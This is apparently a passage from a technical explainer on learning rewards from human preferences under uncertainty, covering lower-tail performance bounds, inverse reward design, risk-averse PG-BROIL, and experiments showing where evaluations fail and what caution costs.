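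An earlier version of the method, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), had the opposite pattern of success and failure. Its bounds for Breakout are in exactly the right order, with the policy that never releases the ball at the bottom. In Enduro, the policy with the highest true score, 569.7, has the lowest bound. The two versions learned features and scaled weights differently, and the policy that never releases the ball ran for about 100,000 steps in the first version and 7,000 in the second. A tester who did not know the game scores could not have told which version to trust in which game.

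Methods that generate plausible rewards with less computation also had problems. Brown and colleagues tried *dropout*, which creates variants of one network by switching off random parts of it. In Breakout, dropout gave a bound of 3,912 to the policy that never releases the ball and at most 77 to any other policy. An ensemble of five networks ranked the inactive policy last in four of the five games, but it also gave very low bounds to some of the best policies.

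### When every plausible reward has the same blind spot

A lower-tail bound can signal an error only if some plausible rewards do not share it. In the five-cell corridor, suppose a program infers weights from trajectories with the coin in cell 5, then evaluates a policy that walks right when the coin is in cell 1. If the features are the coin and cell 5, the plausible weights include (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, walking right is worth 0, 0.45 or 0.9 under these rewards, and the value of 0 signals a possible error. If there is no feature for the coin, walking right is worth 0.9 under every plausible reward. The bound is then 0.9 although the true return is 0, and sampling more rewards would not change the bound.

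This happened in the submarine game Seaquest. A policy that did nothing scored 0 points but had a bound of 842.5, while the highest bound for any policy that played was 25.4. Doing nothing kept the submarine alive until the emulator stopped after about 100,000 steps, about 44 times as long as skilled play lasted. On average, the sampled rewards gave both kinds of behaviour about 0.025 per step, so the longer game accumulated a much higher total. After the researchers added one ranked example of doing nothing, the do-nothing policy's bound fell to −578.2, the lowest of all.

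Comparing runs of equal length can remove some of this advantage. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier without firing scored 0 but had a higher bound than one who shot only some of the aliens and scored 315. The order reversed when the researchers compared only the first 600 steps. Comparing equal lengths would not have been enough in Seaquest, because inactivity and skilled play had about the same average reward per step.

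Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend on good features, enough sampling and accurate preferences. The set of plausible rewards can't reveal that a feature is missing, so other evidence is needed. Testers can include lazy, evasive and obstructive policies in the test and have people rank them. If a policy that people find useless gets a high bound, the plausible rewards share an error.

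### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Plausible rewards can also guide the policy. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, but forgets that the robot may encounter lava. Like He and Dragan's later search, the method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. Those environments contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it.

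The robot samples many plausible rewards and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it. In the simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They did so even when they had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per square. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

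Planning for the worst case requires a common reference point for all the rewards. Suppose two plausible rewards score two paths as follows:

| | First reward | Second reward | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path X | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Path Y | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The robot picks path Y. If the second reward gave 3 more points to both paths, it would still score Y higher, but the worst scores would be 4 for X and 3 for Y, so the robot would pick X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the best was the average behaviour in the training environment. The same problem affects lower-tail bounds. A tester can avoid it by calculating how much better the new policy is than the current one under each plausible reward, and taking the bound on that difference.

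Considering only the worst reward can make a robot extremely timid. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced PG-BROIL, which maximises a mixture of two quantities:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^R(\pi)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_R\big[V^R(\pi)\big]$$

The parameter λ sets the balance between the policy's mean return over the plausible rewards and its conditional value at risk, which here is its mean return under the rewards where it does worst. At λ = 1 only the overall mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count.

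They tested PG-BROIL under distribution shift in a reaching task like the one described earlier. The program learned from five comparisons, in which the arm never entered one region of the tabletop. In the test, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. All the plausible rewards gave the target a high value, but their weights for the region ranged from −1 to +1. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in each place.

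| Method | Uncertain region | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting single reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean of the plausible rewards | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 | 102.0 |
| GAIL (imitates the demonstrations) | 2.3 | 5.1 |

The best-fitting reward and the mean reward happened to give the region a positive weight, so policies trained on them often entered it. PG-BROIL avoided the region and reached the target at least as well as those policies did. GAIL also avoided the region but seldom reached the target, so it would have looked almost as good as PG-BROIL if only unsafe steps had been counted.

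The experiment used only three seeds, and the results varied a lot between runs. The researchers also gave the program a feature that marked the uncertain region. Without it, no plausible reward could have penalised the region, and nothing would have led PG-BROIL to avoid it. In two other experiments they reported the best value of λ, which a developer could not identify without some measure of true performance.

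### The cost of caution

If the unfamiliar region had been harmless or useful, avoiding it would have been a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Javed and colleagues used a navigation task with terrain that was worth crossing on average but carried a 5% chance of a very large penalty. The robot took longer detours as it gave more weight to the bad cases. At λ = 0, training became unstable, and the policy did worse than the one at λ = 0.2 on both mean return and risk.

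Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) measured this effect in 100 random gridworlds. Their method, QVIRL, approximates the distribution of plausible rewards with a neural network, which makes it practical for large problems. They compared it with ValueWalk, a slower but more accurate sampling method. For each method, they trained one policy to maximise the mean return over the plausible rewards and a cautious one to maximise the mean of the worst 10% of those returns. Returns are normalised as before, except that the best achievable true return is 100 instead of 1. The last two columns use ValueWalk's rewards throughout.

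| Policy | True return | Mean over plausible rewards | Mean over worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, ordinary | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, ordinary | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With QVIRL, caution reduced the mean return by 16.8 points and improved the worst cases by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. With ValueWalk, it reduced the mean by 4.4 points and improved the worst cases by 2.2. How much caution lowers the mean return therefore depends heavily on how accurately the program estimates which rewards are plausible, especially the bad ones. Caution can even raise the mean return. With AVRIL, an older method whose estimates are much less accurate, the cautious policy had a true return of 36.7, compared with −22.2 for the ordinary one.

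In the last row, the best possible policy has a mean of −4.1 over the worst 10% of plausible rewards, so it would fail a test that required a high score on this measure. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy does not avoid the other squares. The low score is due to limited data rather than a bad policy, as with the best Breakout policy.

Ignoring uncertain situations during learning can also hurt performance. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer. Their program adds a bonus to plans whose outcome or reward it cannot predict well, and favours uncertain, promising trajectories when it requests comparisons. Removing both features lowered average success over the course of training from 76.1% to 62.6%, and from 77.7% to 43.7% for opening a drawer.

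The version without bonuses ignored uncertainty rather than avoiding it, so the 13.5-point fall does not measure the effect of caution. A program that avoided uncertain situations might learn even more slowly, because it would collect little data about them. In simulation, where mistakes do little harm, a developer can have the program seek out uncertain situations and ask people about them. In real use, the robot can then avoid situations that are still uncertain or ask for help.
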